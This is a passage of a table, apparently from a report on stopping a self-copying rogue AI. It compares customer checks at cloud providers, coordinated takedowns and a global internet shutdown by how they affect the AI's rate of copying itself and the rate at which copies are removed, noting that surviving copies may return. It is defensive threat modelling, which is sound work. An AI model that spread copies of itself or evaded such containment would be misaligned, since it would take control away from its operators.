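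| Customer checks | Give the provider a second off switch | Make it harder to rent more computers | Strong against renters, weak against thieves | Fewer machines and higher removal rate |
| Coordinated takedown | Unnecessary | Useful if it has accounts with many companies | Can remove many copies, but survivors may return | Higher removal rate, perhaps briefly |
| Global internet shutdown | Unnecessary | Out of proportion while its operator can stop it | Stops most copying but removes nothing | Lower copying rate until connections return |
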